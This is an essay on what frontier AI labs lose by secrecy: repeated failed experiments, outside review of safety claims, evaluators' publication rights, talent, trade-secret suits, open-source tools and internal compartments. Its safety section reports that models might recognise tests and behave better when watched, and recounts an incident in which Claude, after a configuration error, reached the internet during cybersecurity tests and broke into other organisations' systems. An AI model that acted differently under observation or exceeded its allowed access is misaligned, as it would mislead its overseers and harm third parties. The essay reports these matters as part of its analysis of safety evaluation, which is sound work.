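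A list of failures can save a rival a lot of money. Suppose again that a company has ten ideas to test at $50 million each, and would spend $275 million on average to find the one that works. If a former employee of another lab reveals that six of the ideas failed there, four remain and the average falls to $125 million. The company still doesn't know which idea works, but it can use the list without extra chips, which a stolen training method might require.

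The lab that ran the tests makes a similar saving whenever a new team proposes an idea that has already failed, if somebody recorded the failure and the team can find the record.

A test can also reject a good idea. Suppose ten of a hundred ideas are good, and the lab's tests miss a good idea one time in five. The lab will accept eight good ideas and reject two, along with the ninety bad ones. Such mistakes are likely in AI because some techniques have no effect in a small test and help only in a large run. If the results stay secret, no outsider can point out that one of the ninety-two rejected ideas works under other conditions. A rival that unknowingly repeated the tests might discover this, but at least ninety of the ideas it retested would be bad.

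Openness would probably prevent only some of this waste. Researchers in most fields seldom publish failures, and *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that labs leave even useful safety results unpublished because writing them up takes so long. A lab that decided to publish would probably share its best methods and few of its failures.

### Fast feedback on capability

An AI engineer who is wrong about a training method can usually find out without help from rivals. A lab can often test a new method within days by training one model with it and another with the old method on the same data, then comparing their loss on text that neither has seen. Benchmarks then show whether the gain carries over to mathematics or code, and paying customers show whether it matters in real work. By contrast, a secret cipher can look sound for years until somebody breaks it, and nobody can be sure that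 an untested weapon will work.

However, experiments compare only the options that researchers think of trying. Developers trained oversized models until 2022 partly because they followed scaling laws that OpenAI researchers had published in 2020. DeepMind researchers then published a better recipe. Developers had plenty of loss measurements during those two years, but they could not learn from them about a better recipe that nobody had run. If both labs had kept such work secret, DeepMind might still have found the better recipe, but OpenAI would have had to find it separately.

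Tests also become less informative once models pass them. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on. A lab with customers still gets some feedback after it runs out of benchmarks, because customers keep bringing harder problems.

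For most improvements in capability, a lab with this feedback loses little by doing without outside criticism. The main exception is when everyone in the lab shares a mistaken assumption.

### Safety claims and rare failures

Safety claims are harder to test because a lab often has to show that something will not happen, such as a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend (misalignment). If a model would do serious damage once in ten million tasks, a lab that watched a million tasks would have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. After n tasks without a failure, the lab could say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 3 ÷ n. It would need about thirty million tasks without a failure to rule out a rate of one in ten million.

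Even thirty million clean tasks would prove little if the model recognized them as tests and behaved better as a result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists this possibility among the limitations of its safety case, along with the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving personal views, adds that training may simply have taught models to do well on the alignment tests that companies report.

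Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has missed. It combines arguments from its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training processes, the way it trained the current models and the results of its alignment tests. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

Combining arguments that a model has no hidden misalignment makes sense if the arguments are independent. Four independent arguments that each cut the odds of misalignment to a third would together cut them to 1/81 of the starting figure. But if all four wrongly assumed that models behave the same way in tests as in use, they could all fail at once. More tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem, but a critic who did not share the assumption might.

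METR published an outside review of this safety case, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

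The review was fairly limited because the reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

METR had used a similar argument in the spring, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026). It found the evidence inadequate to show that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It still agreed with the conclusion, because later tests suggested that the model wasn't capable enough, as did the absence of any report that it had automated an important field.

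Feedback on capability can therefore support a safety claim, but only while models are too weak to do the harm in question. By November that support was weaker. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the risk of catastrophe low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Once a model can do serious harm, the lab has to show that it won't, and ordinary experiments are much worse at showing that.

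### Mistakes that Anthropic missed

Outside reviewers have caught simple errors as well as weak arguments. In its spring review, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative answer in a survey about model use. METR also criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions.

On another occasion, Anthropic found a mistake while preparing for an outside review. During some cybersecurity tests, Claude was supposed to be in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected it to the internet and it broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three such incidents in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts, which the company identified in August while assembling material for METR.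 Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those, and the company found no further cases of similar severity. Few outsiders could have run this search, since it required access to the transcripts and a lot of compute. But Anthropic widened the search only after its preparations for METR had exposed the gap.

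Some errors lasted longer. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that look for dangerous use. The company then retroactively raised its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses disclosures that include direct training on misaligned behaviour during a production run and an instance in which agents with access to sensitive resources were unmonitored.

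All these examples come from Anthropic. Outsiders know about its errors because it published a 186-page risk report and let METR examine parts of it. A lab that disclosed nothing would appear to have made no errors, so these examples don't show that Anthropic makes more than its rivals.

Safety errors can also slow a lab's research. Cotra writes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after a wave of misalignment incidents. If outside critics would have caught some of the underlying problems sooner, isolation caused part of that delay.

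### Safety research that stays inside

Labs could get more criticism of their safety methods by publishing them, but they keep some of their safety research internal. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from current and former staff, though its author calls parts of it speculative. Calvin French-Owen, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that most of its safety work was unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said the company published most of its research relevant to existential risk. Both could be right, because the work French-Owen described focused on practical problems such as hate speech and abuse. Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled resistance to publishing research that drew attention to existential risk.

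Labs differ in how freely they let researchers publish. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Two Anthropic researchers said they had a good deal of freedom to publish, though teams weighed how useful a paper would be against the effort of writing it.

The author thinks lack of time and the small size of many advances probably explain most of the unpublished work. Labs also have good reason to withhold instructions for bypassing a model's safeguards. Other safety research could help competitors build better products. For example, researchers intended RLHF as an alignment technique, and it also helped make chatbots profitable.

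A company may also have less creditable motives for secrecy. It might want to be known as the only safe lab, or to hide a problem it cannot solve or a remedy it doesn't want to pay for. There is little evidence of these motives in AI, but there is a precedent among makers of self-driving cars. In a study by Sandhaus and colleagues, people in that industry explained why companies were reluctant to share crash data, and one called data "the new gold".

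When labs withhold safety research, each has to do the same work itself, and outside researchers have to guess which problems the labs have already studied. A lab that does the work itself may understand the result better, which offsets some of the waste. According to Cotra, researchers at AI companies already read one another's papers and risk reports to learn about alignment training and monitoring, but the documents seldom contain enough detail. Labs could share the missing details privately, but competitors find this difficult for legal and social reasons.

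### What may an outside evaluator publish?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said external evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. According to its two unnamed sources, the companies feared that people working inside a lab could take its secrets to rivals. The precautions under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once.

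According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved beyond that position. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had already worked with chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It kept a right to approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removed secret details, and evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

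Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety: some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. An evaluator who moved between labs could easily carry a short idea or a list of failed experiments from one to another, so the labs' fear of leaks is reasonable. But barring evaluators from assessing a second lab would make it harder for them to judge whether the first lab's practices were unusual.

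Another of Reuters' sources raised a more serious objection, that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what labs regard as crucial intellectual property. The amount of overlap seems to depend on the subject. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk from AI agents used inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions it marks, redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research that autumn, the company redacted most of the best evidence. Such evidence describes how a lab makes progress, which is what competitors most want to know.

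METR had unusually good access for the autumn study. From 15 October, six of its staff could use Anthropic's internal systems almost as freely as the company's own risk team, working on company hardware in its offices (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and say that Anthropic had made redactions. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers learned what METR thought and roughly what kind of evidence it had seen, but they could not check its reasoning.

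Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable but wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, because otherwise outsiders cannot tell a rigorous evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company. Outsiders also have different incentives from the labs, since an accident could harm them and they have less to gain from faster progress.

A lab that cares mainly about its lead can still get much of the benefit of criticism from a confidential review. For *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report, the company supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could see what the public version left out. METR later found the survey error without Anthropic having to publish its training methods. A few reviewers can correct a miscounted answer as well as a whole field could, but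 they are a poorer substitute when the evidence is ambiguous, as much of it was in the autumn study.

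## What does a closed lab lose in academic talent and open software?

A lab needs researchers who want to stay for years. Many of them come from universities, where scientists build careers by publishing and learn to program with free software that anyone can read and change. A lab that stops publishing asks them to give up something they may value. If it also stops sharing code, it has to maintain more of that code itself.

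### What publishing is worth to a scientist

In most of science, credit goes to whoever publishes a discovery first, and that credit helps them get jobs, grants and prizes. If scientists care about this credit, a company that forbids publication should have to pay them more. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (1999) tested this prediction on biologists looking for permanent jobs.

A simple comparison of salaries would mislead, because the best scientists tend to get both high pay and freedom to publish. Stern avoided the problem by comparing several offers to the same person. He gathered data from 107 biologists in 1998 and 1999, and kept the 66 who had at least two research offers. They had 166 offers between them, though only 123 came with usable salary details. In outline, he fitted this equation:

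ln(salary) = personal effect + θ × (publishing allowed) + other features of the job + remainder

The personal effect captures how much employers in general will pay for that scientist. "Publishing allowed" is 1 or 0, so θ measures the difference in log pay when the same person is allowed to publish. Stern's basic estimate of θ was −0.27, and e^−0.27 is about 0.76, so a job that allowed publication paid about 24% less than one that didn't. Without the personal effect, θ was 0.03, too close to zero to indicate a difference in pay.

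The result rests on very little data. More than 90% of the offers allowed publication, so at most about a dozen could have forbidden it. When Stern left out university jobs, the discount shrank and became only marginally significant.

Companies may have a second reason to let staff publish. Stern describes open science as a possible "ticket of admission", because a company that takes part may hear of discoveries earlier and in more detail. That would make its scientists more productive, and they might share the gain through higher pay. Stern instead found lower pay, which suggests that scientists' taste for publishing had the larger effect on salaries. Companies may still benefit from taking part.

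### Scientists who will stay silent for nothing

The discount varies widely from person to person. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering who were about to look for work. Some would refuse to give up publishing at almost any price, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay.

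In an earlier survey for *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in industrial jobs that differed only in the opportunity to publish. Some wanted to publish to advance science, others wanted better career prospects or funding, and a few seemed to regard publishing as a burden. The motive matters to an employer because someone who publishes to impress future employers may accept less pay now, then ask for more later or leave.

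A secretive company can therefore keep its wage bill down by hiring people who care little about publishing. Many such people are likely to apply. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) found that doctoral students who prefer industry have a weaker "taste for science" and care more about salary and resources. But the company risks hiring weaker researchers. In the 2014 survey, candidates who rated themselves highly or trained at top institutions demanded more to give up publishing, and the 2010 paper concluded that companies were unlikely to recruit top scientists without letting them publish.

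These surveys asked about hypothetical jobs, and people who ask for high pay in a questionnaire may behave differently when they get a real offer. The researchers also answered before AI companies began paying today's salaries.

### Has AI pay swamped the effect?

Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn roughly $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI, about twice as much as their counterparts at DeepSeek even after adjusting for living costs. Most of this gap probably comes from the difference between the American and Chinese job markets, though it also looks like Stern's discount on a larger scale, since DeepSeek publishes far more of its methods. At the very top, Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years (Schneier on Security, *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, 2026).

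If Stern's estimate applied in full to a closed lab that paid 1,000 researchers $350,000 each, the lab could let them publish, hire the same people for about $267,000 each, and save $83 million a year. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, so at that rate the saving would be less than half a percent of a year's compute spending. In the laboratories Stern had in mind, salaries might make up two-thirds of research spending, and a 20% discount on them would have let a company employ nearly 15% more scientists. A frontier lab can afford the higher salaries for researchers who can't publish because they add little to what it already spends on chips.

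A closed lab cannot hire researchers who refuse to work in secret at any salary, and losing them may hurt it more than paying higher salaries does. There is little sign of a general shortage of applicants, though. The Information reported that a line of young AI PhDs constantly surrounded OpenAI's booth at a large machine-learning conference in Seoul in July 2026. Schneier on Security cites a model based on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times as likely to move to industry within a year as researchers ten years in with average citations. The model compares two extreme groups and covers all of industry, not just closed labs, but it suggests that researchers with the best publication records are among the most likely to leave academia.

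Some people refuse to work at AI labs. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, worries that the flow of professors and students out of universities will leave society without the expertise to govern AI. This could eventually hurt the labs too, because universities train the people the labs recruit. A single lab could do little about this by publishing more, since universities would still lose the people it hired.

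Labs also offer things that a university cannot. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), top researchers care deeply about access to computing power, influence over what a company builds and freedom to pursue the approach they prefer. A scientist who gives up publishing to join a frontier lab may be able to run experiments that nobody outside can. A weapons laboratory could make a similar offer to a physicist, but few civilian companies could have made one to Stern's biologists.

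### When labs changed their rules

Apple's AI staff hardly published for years, and in 2015 academics complained in the press that this cut the company off from their field and hurt its recruiting. In December 2016 Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a Carnegie Mellon professor who had just become Apple's director of AI research, announced that its researchers could publish. Their first paper appeared that month and won a best-paper award at a leading computer-vision conference the next year.

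Apple's change of policy is good evidence that the company thought it was losing recruits because of secrecy. How many it gained from the change is much harder to say, because Apple was also spending more on AI in the following years, when it hired some prominent researchers. People still left after Apple allowed them to publish. In July 2025 Ruoming Pang, who led the team that built Apple's language models, left for Meta, which had reportedly offered him more than $200 million.

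Google DeepMind began vetting papers more strictly, seven current and former scientists told the Financial Times, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that some papers were embargoed for six months, researchers needed several approvals, and managers blocked some papers outright. The company also held back work that showed weaknesses in its own models or in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. One DeepMind researcher could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper now, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

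The Financial Times said that the new reviews had contributed to some departures, and a former researcher told the newspaper that being unable to publish kills a research career. Many more people left in 2026. Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, left for OpenAI in June, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic the same week.

*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites three current employees and one former employee on why people left. They mentioned aggressive poaching, frustration at falling behind, burnout and the hope of getting rich from shares in companies about to go public, but not publication rules. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned over Google's contract with the Pentagon. Four people cannot speak for everyone who left, but the destinations support their account. OpenAI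 and Anthropic also keep their main training methods secret, so anyone who moved there for openness would have been disappointed.

Losing control over their own research may have mattered more to some. Google had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors within a year, according to a Financial Times analysis described in PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. Stern's biologists also accepted lower salaries in jobs that let them continue their own research, although that result weakened when he allowed for the type of employer. This loss of freedom is separate from secrecy, because a company can impose either without the other.

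Yann LeCun's departure from Meta followed disagreements over both publication and research direction. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, founded the company's AI research laboratory in 2013 on the condition that it would publish. In October 2025 the press reported that Meta had added another review before its researchers could publish, and that LeCun had talked of stepping down. But when he announced in November that he was leaving, the reason he gave was that he wanted to start a company to develop systems that learn how the physical world behaves. He considered this approach more promising than the language models on which Meta was concentrating. He later complained about being told what to research. The publication rules may have hastened his departure, but he and Meta would still have disagreed about research without them.

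People who left OpenAI have more directly blamed limits on publishing. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, said on leaving in October 2024 that he was struggling to publish on "all the topics that are important to me", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. The researcher in the headline accused OpenAI of suppressing research, and unnamed insiders thought the company had grown more cautious about studies of AI's economic harm.

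Enforcing secrecy can also cause conflict with staff. In October 2026, OpenAI parted ways with three safety researchers who, it said, had broken its rules for handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The three disputed their dismissals in an open letter and warned of a "chilling" effect on other employees (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*).

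Brundage studied policy, and a policy study that stays inside a company cannot influence the public debate. But a better training method is useful to its inventor's employer even if it stays secret. Secrecy therefore seems most likely to drive away people who study AI's risks and effects, who are also most likely to notice a lab's mistakes about safety.

### Secrets that leave with people

Researchers who change jobs take knowledge with them. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), the most coveted researchers bring judgement about which ideas to pursue and experience of running enormous experiments. Much of this is tacit. New employees also know which approaches failed at their last lab.

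Even a small group has trouble keeping a secret if its members change jobs often. Suppose twenty people know a method and each has a 10% chance of moving to a rival in any year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them leaves within six months is

1 − 0.9^(20 × 0.5) ≈ 65%

The method may be out of date by then. But people tend to leave in groups, because one prominent person who leaves often recruits others. All eleven people who founded xAI with Elon Musk have left it, according to The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026).

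California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has refused since 1872 to enforce most non-compete clauses, which bar employees from joining a competitor. Employers can still sue over stolen secrets. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that a company may hire hundreds of a competitor's employees but is in trouble if they bring confidential documents and it uses them.

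British law gives employers more protection for their secrets, because courts there can enforce a non-compete clause that goes no further than the employer reasonably needs. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind used such clauses to keep some staff in Britain from working for competitors for six months or a year, and paid some of them during that time. If a training method is useful for only six months, even the shorter period could keep it from competitors until most of its value is gone.

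Paying a departing researcher for a year costs a lab little compared with the experiments behind an important method. However, a researcher who expects to spend a year idle in a fast-moving field may choose a different employer at the start. Noncompete clauses also only delay a move, and Jumper and two other AlphaFold researchers based in London still went to Anthropic.

American companies increasingly sue over trade secrets instead. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attribute the appeal of these suits to fierce competition for engineers and weak protection from other intellectual property law. A patent, for example, requires the inventor to publish the invention.

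xAI's case shows how hard it is to win one. In August 2025 the company sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, claiming that he had admitted taking secrets about its Grok models, and a month later it sued OpenAI, which had been recruiting him. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026. The complaint showed no misconduct by OpenAI, she wrote, and pointed instead to eight employees who had left for it at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

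xAI tried again, with new details about a presentation Li had given during recruitment. In June Lin dismissed the case for good. Asking candidates about past projects is a routine part of hiring, she reasoned, and a different ruling could make employers liable whenever they did it, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports. OpenAI said that Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. Li denies wrongdoing. xAI's separate suit against him was still active in June, and the FBI had opened its own investigation, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden.

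Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, concerns consumer devices rather than AI methods, but it tests the same boundary. Apple accuses OpenAI's hardware chief, Tang Tan, of using Apple's internal codenames in recruitment and encouraging candidates to share secrets (Fortune, 2026). Apple later said that at least eleven more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*.

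OpenAI countersued on 27 November, accusing Apple of stealing its secrets and using employment practices to "trap" people who wanted to leave, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026). Apple denies this and says OpenAI is already under orders to stop using Apple's confidential information.

Prosecutors have had more success when someone copied files, which leaves a trail that remembering a failed experiment does not. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had taken thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese technology companies.

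A bomb designer who left Los Alamos in the 1950s could work at a university, in ordinary industry or at Livermore, the only other American laboratory that designed nuclear weapons. American law made it a crime to pass on design secrets, even from memory, and no civilian employer had a use for them. When Condon went back to Westinghouse in 1943, the Manhattan Project lost a physicist, but his return did not give Westinghouse a bomb programme. By contrast, a researcher who moves from one frontier AI lab to another may bring an insight that the new lab can use the same week.

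Frontier labs recover some of this loss by hiring from one another. Lilian Weng, who left OpenAI and later co-founded the startup Thinking Machines, was reportedly returning to OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Such moves bring labs ideas they might otherwise have missed, but weaken the advantage labs get from secrecy. They also disrupt research, as projects lose people who know how they work, and companies pay repeatedly to recruit from the same small group.

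### The tools that labs share

A new employee from a university can be useful quickly because labs and universities use much of the same software. Engineers usually build training systems on open-source tools, whose code anyone may read, use and change.

An engineer describes a network in PyTorch or JAX, and the software works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, which is the central calculation of training. Triton saves chip time by making individual calculations faster, and vLLM saves it by managing memory when a model answers many users at once.

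| Tool | Purpose | Origin and funding | Known use by AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Building and training networks | Meta; since 2022 a foundation whose founding members included AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia | OpenAI made it its standard in 2020; Meta and DeepSeek also use it |
| JAX | The same, with strong support for Google's own chips | Google | Google trained Gemini with it; xAI used it for Grok-1 |
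| Triton | Writing fast programs for AI chips | OpenAI; AMD and Intel have adapted it to their chips | OpenAI; PyTorch's compiler also produces Triton code |
| vLLM | Running finished models for many users | University of California, Berkeley; part of the PyTorch Foundation since 2025 | DeepSeek built its own system from an early copy |

Most of this evidence comes from the companies' own statements, some of them several years old. Closed labs seldom describe the software they use today, and the largest probably run their models for customers on systems they wrote themselves. The evidence that closed labs depend on open software is therefore stronger for PyTorch and JAX than for vLLM.

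A lab that publishes nothing can still use all four tools, but it depends on other people's openness to do so. Even some very secretive organisations release free software. Scientists at Livermore, a laboratory that still designs nuclear weapons, created Spack, a free tool that many other research centres now use to install scientific software. In 2019 the NSA released Ghidra, a program for analysing other programs, for free. Wired reported that the agency saw this partly as a way to recruit, since new employees would arrive already knowing how to use it.

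OpenAI gets a similar benefit from Triton, a language for programming chips. The company gave the language away without releasing the models it trains with it. Chip makers then made Triton run on their hardware, and engineers elsewhere learned to use it. OpenAI can hire those engineers and choose from more kinds of chip.

### Keeping a private version

Secrecy creates more work when a lab has to change a shared tool. Suppose its new network design needs a calculation that PyTorch handles badly. The lab can offer its improvement to the public project, whose maintainers will then look after it, or keep it secret in a private copy, known as a fork. The public version keeps changing, so the lab has to merge each new release into its fork and repair whatever breaks.

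A frontier lab can afford the routine work of maintaining private changes to open software. If a lab keeps fifty such changes, each release breaks a tenth of them and each repair takes three days, then each release requires fifteen days of work. With a release every two weeks, that is 390 days a year, or nearly two full-time engineers. These figures are hypothetical, but even ten times as much work would be a small expense for a frontier lab.

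Delaying merges can do more damage. A team busy training a model may put off a merge, which makes the next one harder. Eventually the lab's version differs so much from the public one that the lab can no longer take improvements from it and has to write its own.

Software that a company has heavily modified for its own use can be hard to release, even when the company wants to share it. In April 2025, DeepSeek explained why it would not release the system that runs its models. It had started from a copy of vLLM more than a year earlier and had changed it so much for its own models that other people would have trouble using it. The system also relied on DeepSeek's internal tools, and the small research team had no time to maintain a public version. DeepSeek decided instead to release separate components and share its improvements with public projects.

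A closed lab can avoid much of the problem by keeping its secret code in a separate module. PyTorch and JAX both let engineers add their own operations without changing the rest of the tool. The lab can then contribute a general improvement, such as a better way to connect new operations, and keep its own operations private. This works less well when the secret affects the whole system, for example by changing how thousands of chips exchange data.

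### What a contribution reveals

Code written for a particular model can reveal the model's design. In March 2025, programmers added support for Alibaba's Qwen3 models to a widely used public software library about a month before Alibaba released them. The code showed that one version would be a mixture of experts. Alibaba lost little because it was going to publish the weights anyway, but a closed lab in the same position would have shown its competitors part of a design it meant to keep secret.

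Bug reports usually reveal less. In September 2025 Anthropic explained why some of Claude's answers had become worse during the summer. One cause was an error in the Google compiler that translates code into instructions for Google's chips, and Anthropic worked with Google's engineers on a fix. The public explanation mentioned the number format Anthropic's models used to calculate next-token probabilities and a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. These details were far less useful to a competitor than a training recipe. Anthropic could also have reported the error privately, because Google rents it the chips and has good reason to help.

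A lab with no such supplier gets help mainly by contributing to public projects itself. Maintainers are more likely to accept a company's changes, or consider its needs when they plan the next version, if its engineers contribute regularly. This help therefore depends on the lab's own openness, but sharing ordinary engineering work is enough, so the lab can keep its training methods secret.

The open-source tools would probably survive if every frontier lab stopped contributing. AMD needs PyTorch to work well on its chips because customers would otherwise buy Nvidia's, and cloud companies want software that attracts customers to their data centres. These companies profit when anyone trains a model, and they pay engineers to improve tools that the closed labs can use for free.

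## What does it cost to divide a large AI research team into compartments?

Compartments restrict how knowledge spreads within a lab, including knowledge that arrives through new staff and free software. If a lab merely declines to publish, its engineers can still ask one another anything, but in a lab with compartments some of them have to get permission first. How much this hinders research depends on how many people work on the same model and how often they need to know what others are doing.

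### How many people build a frontier model?

Four people wrote the paper on OpenAI's first GPT model in 2018, and 31 wrote the paper on GPT-3 two years later. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 credits more than 250. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 names over 500, and separates core contributors, who worked on the model for at least two-thirds of the project, from contributors who worked on it for at least a fifth. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 has more than 3,000 authors. DeepSeek's report on V3 names only about 200, most of them under research and engineering, which fits Lambert and Brand's description of Chinese teams of two or three hundred.

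Companies choose whom to credit, so these lists are a rough guide. Some include testers, lawyers and managers who never needed to know how the training worked. Company headcounts are an even rougher guide. Calvin French-Owen, the former OpenAI engineer, wrote that the company grew from about 1,000 employees to more than 3,000 in the year before he left in mid-2025, but many of them sold, supported or ran products.

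No lab publishes the number of employees who know a particular insight. The GPT-4 credits give some idea, because they divide people into much smaller groups under headings such as data, distributed training infrastructure, optimisation and architecture, and "training run babysitting". A trick for moving data between chips might concern one of these groups, while a new network design concerns nearly all of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that insights about pretraining often need broad access within research teams. The staff who run the computers may need some details too. A reasonable guess is that between a dozen and a few hundred people need to know any one important insight.

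That is far more than the three inventors at GCHQ, but far fewer than the 130,000 people who worked on the Manhattan Project, most of whom did not need to know what it was for. Few people on an AI lab's research staff can do their jobs without knowing what the work is for.

### Why the work is hard to divide

A change to one part of a model usually affects several others. Suppose a lab decides to build its next model as a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts.

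The people who design the network choose how many experts to have and how the model assigns tokens to them. If most tokens go to a few experts, the others learn little and their chips sit idle, so the training engineers have to keep the load even. The experts are on different chips, so tokens have to travel between machines, and the cluster engineers have to make room for the traffic. The team that serves customers needs enough memory for every expert, including those a given token never uses. The data team is involved too, because a long run of computer code may load the experts differently from a run of novels.

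DeepSeek's V3 shows how closely decisions about hardware and model design depend on one another. Its designers allowed each token to use experts on at most four machines, which limited the slow traffic between machines. They had to understand the hardware to see a reason for this limit, and the mathematics to judge how much it would harm the model's predictions.

Changes can also interact in ways that nobody predicts. If a data team and an architecture team each have ten ideas, they can test every idea separately in 20 experiments, but testing every pair across the two teams would take 100. Labs can rarely run that many at a useful scale, so somebody who knows both lists has to guess which pairs are promising. With a strict barrier between the teams, each may discard an idea that would have worked well with one of the other team's.

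Some insights are much easier to keep within one team than others. FlashAttention, for example, gives the same result as ordinary attention, only faster. One team could write such a program and let colleagues run it, and most of them would never need to know how it worked. A new way of mixing training data is harder to hide from other teams, because they have to adapt to its effects.

Where a lab divides its team may matter as much as how many compartments it creates. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest several possible boundaries, including between network design and data processing, between research prototypes and production systems, and between present capabilities and plans for future research. Separating network design from data processing would disrupt daily work. Restricting access to future plans would probably be less disruptive, since an engineer can finish this year's model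 without knowing what the lab intends to try in two years.

### Five levels of protection

The RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues is the most detailed public account of what compartments would require. They held a two-day workshop with ten experts in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten more experts contributed separately. Before the workshop, participants rated how feasible different kinds of theft were and how well various protections would work. The researchers combined the ratings into "gap scores", which compared the attacker's strength with the defence's, and used them to adjust five bundles of protections. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and asked for comments on a draft.

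This is a sensible way to find out which protections belong together, but a weaker way to find out how they affect research. Only one of the twenty participants was there as an expert in AI research and one as an expert in AI safety, while most of the others specialised in some branch of security. The study also describes costs without estimating them in months or money.

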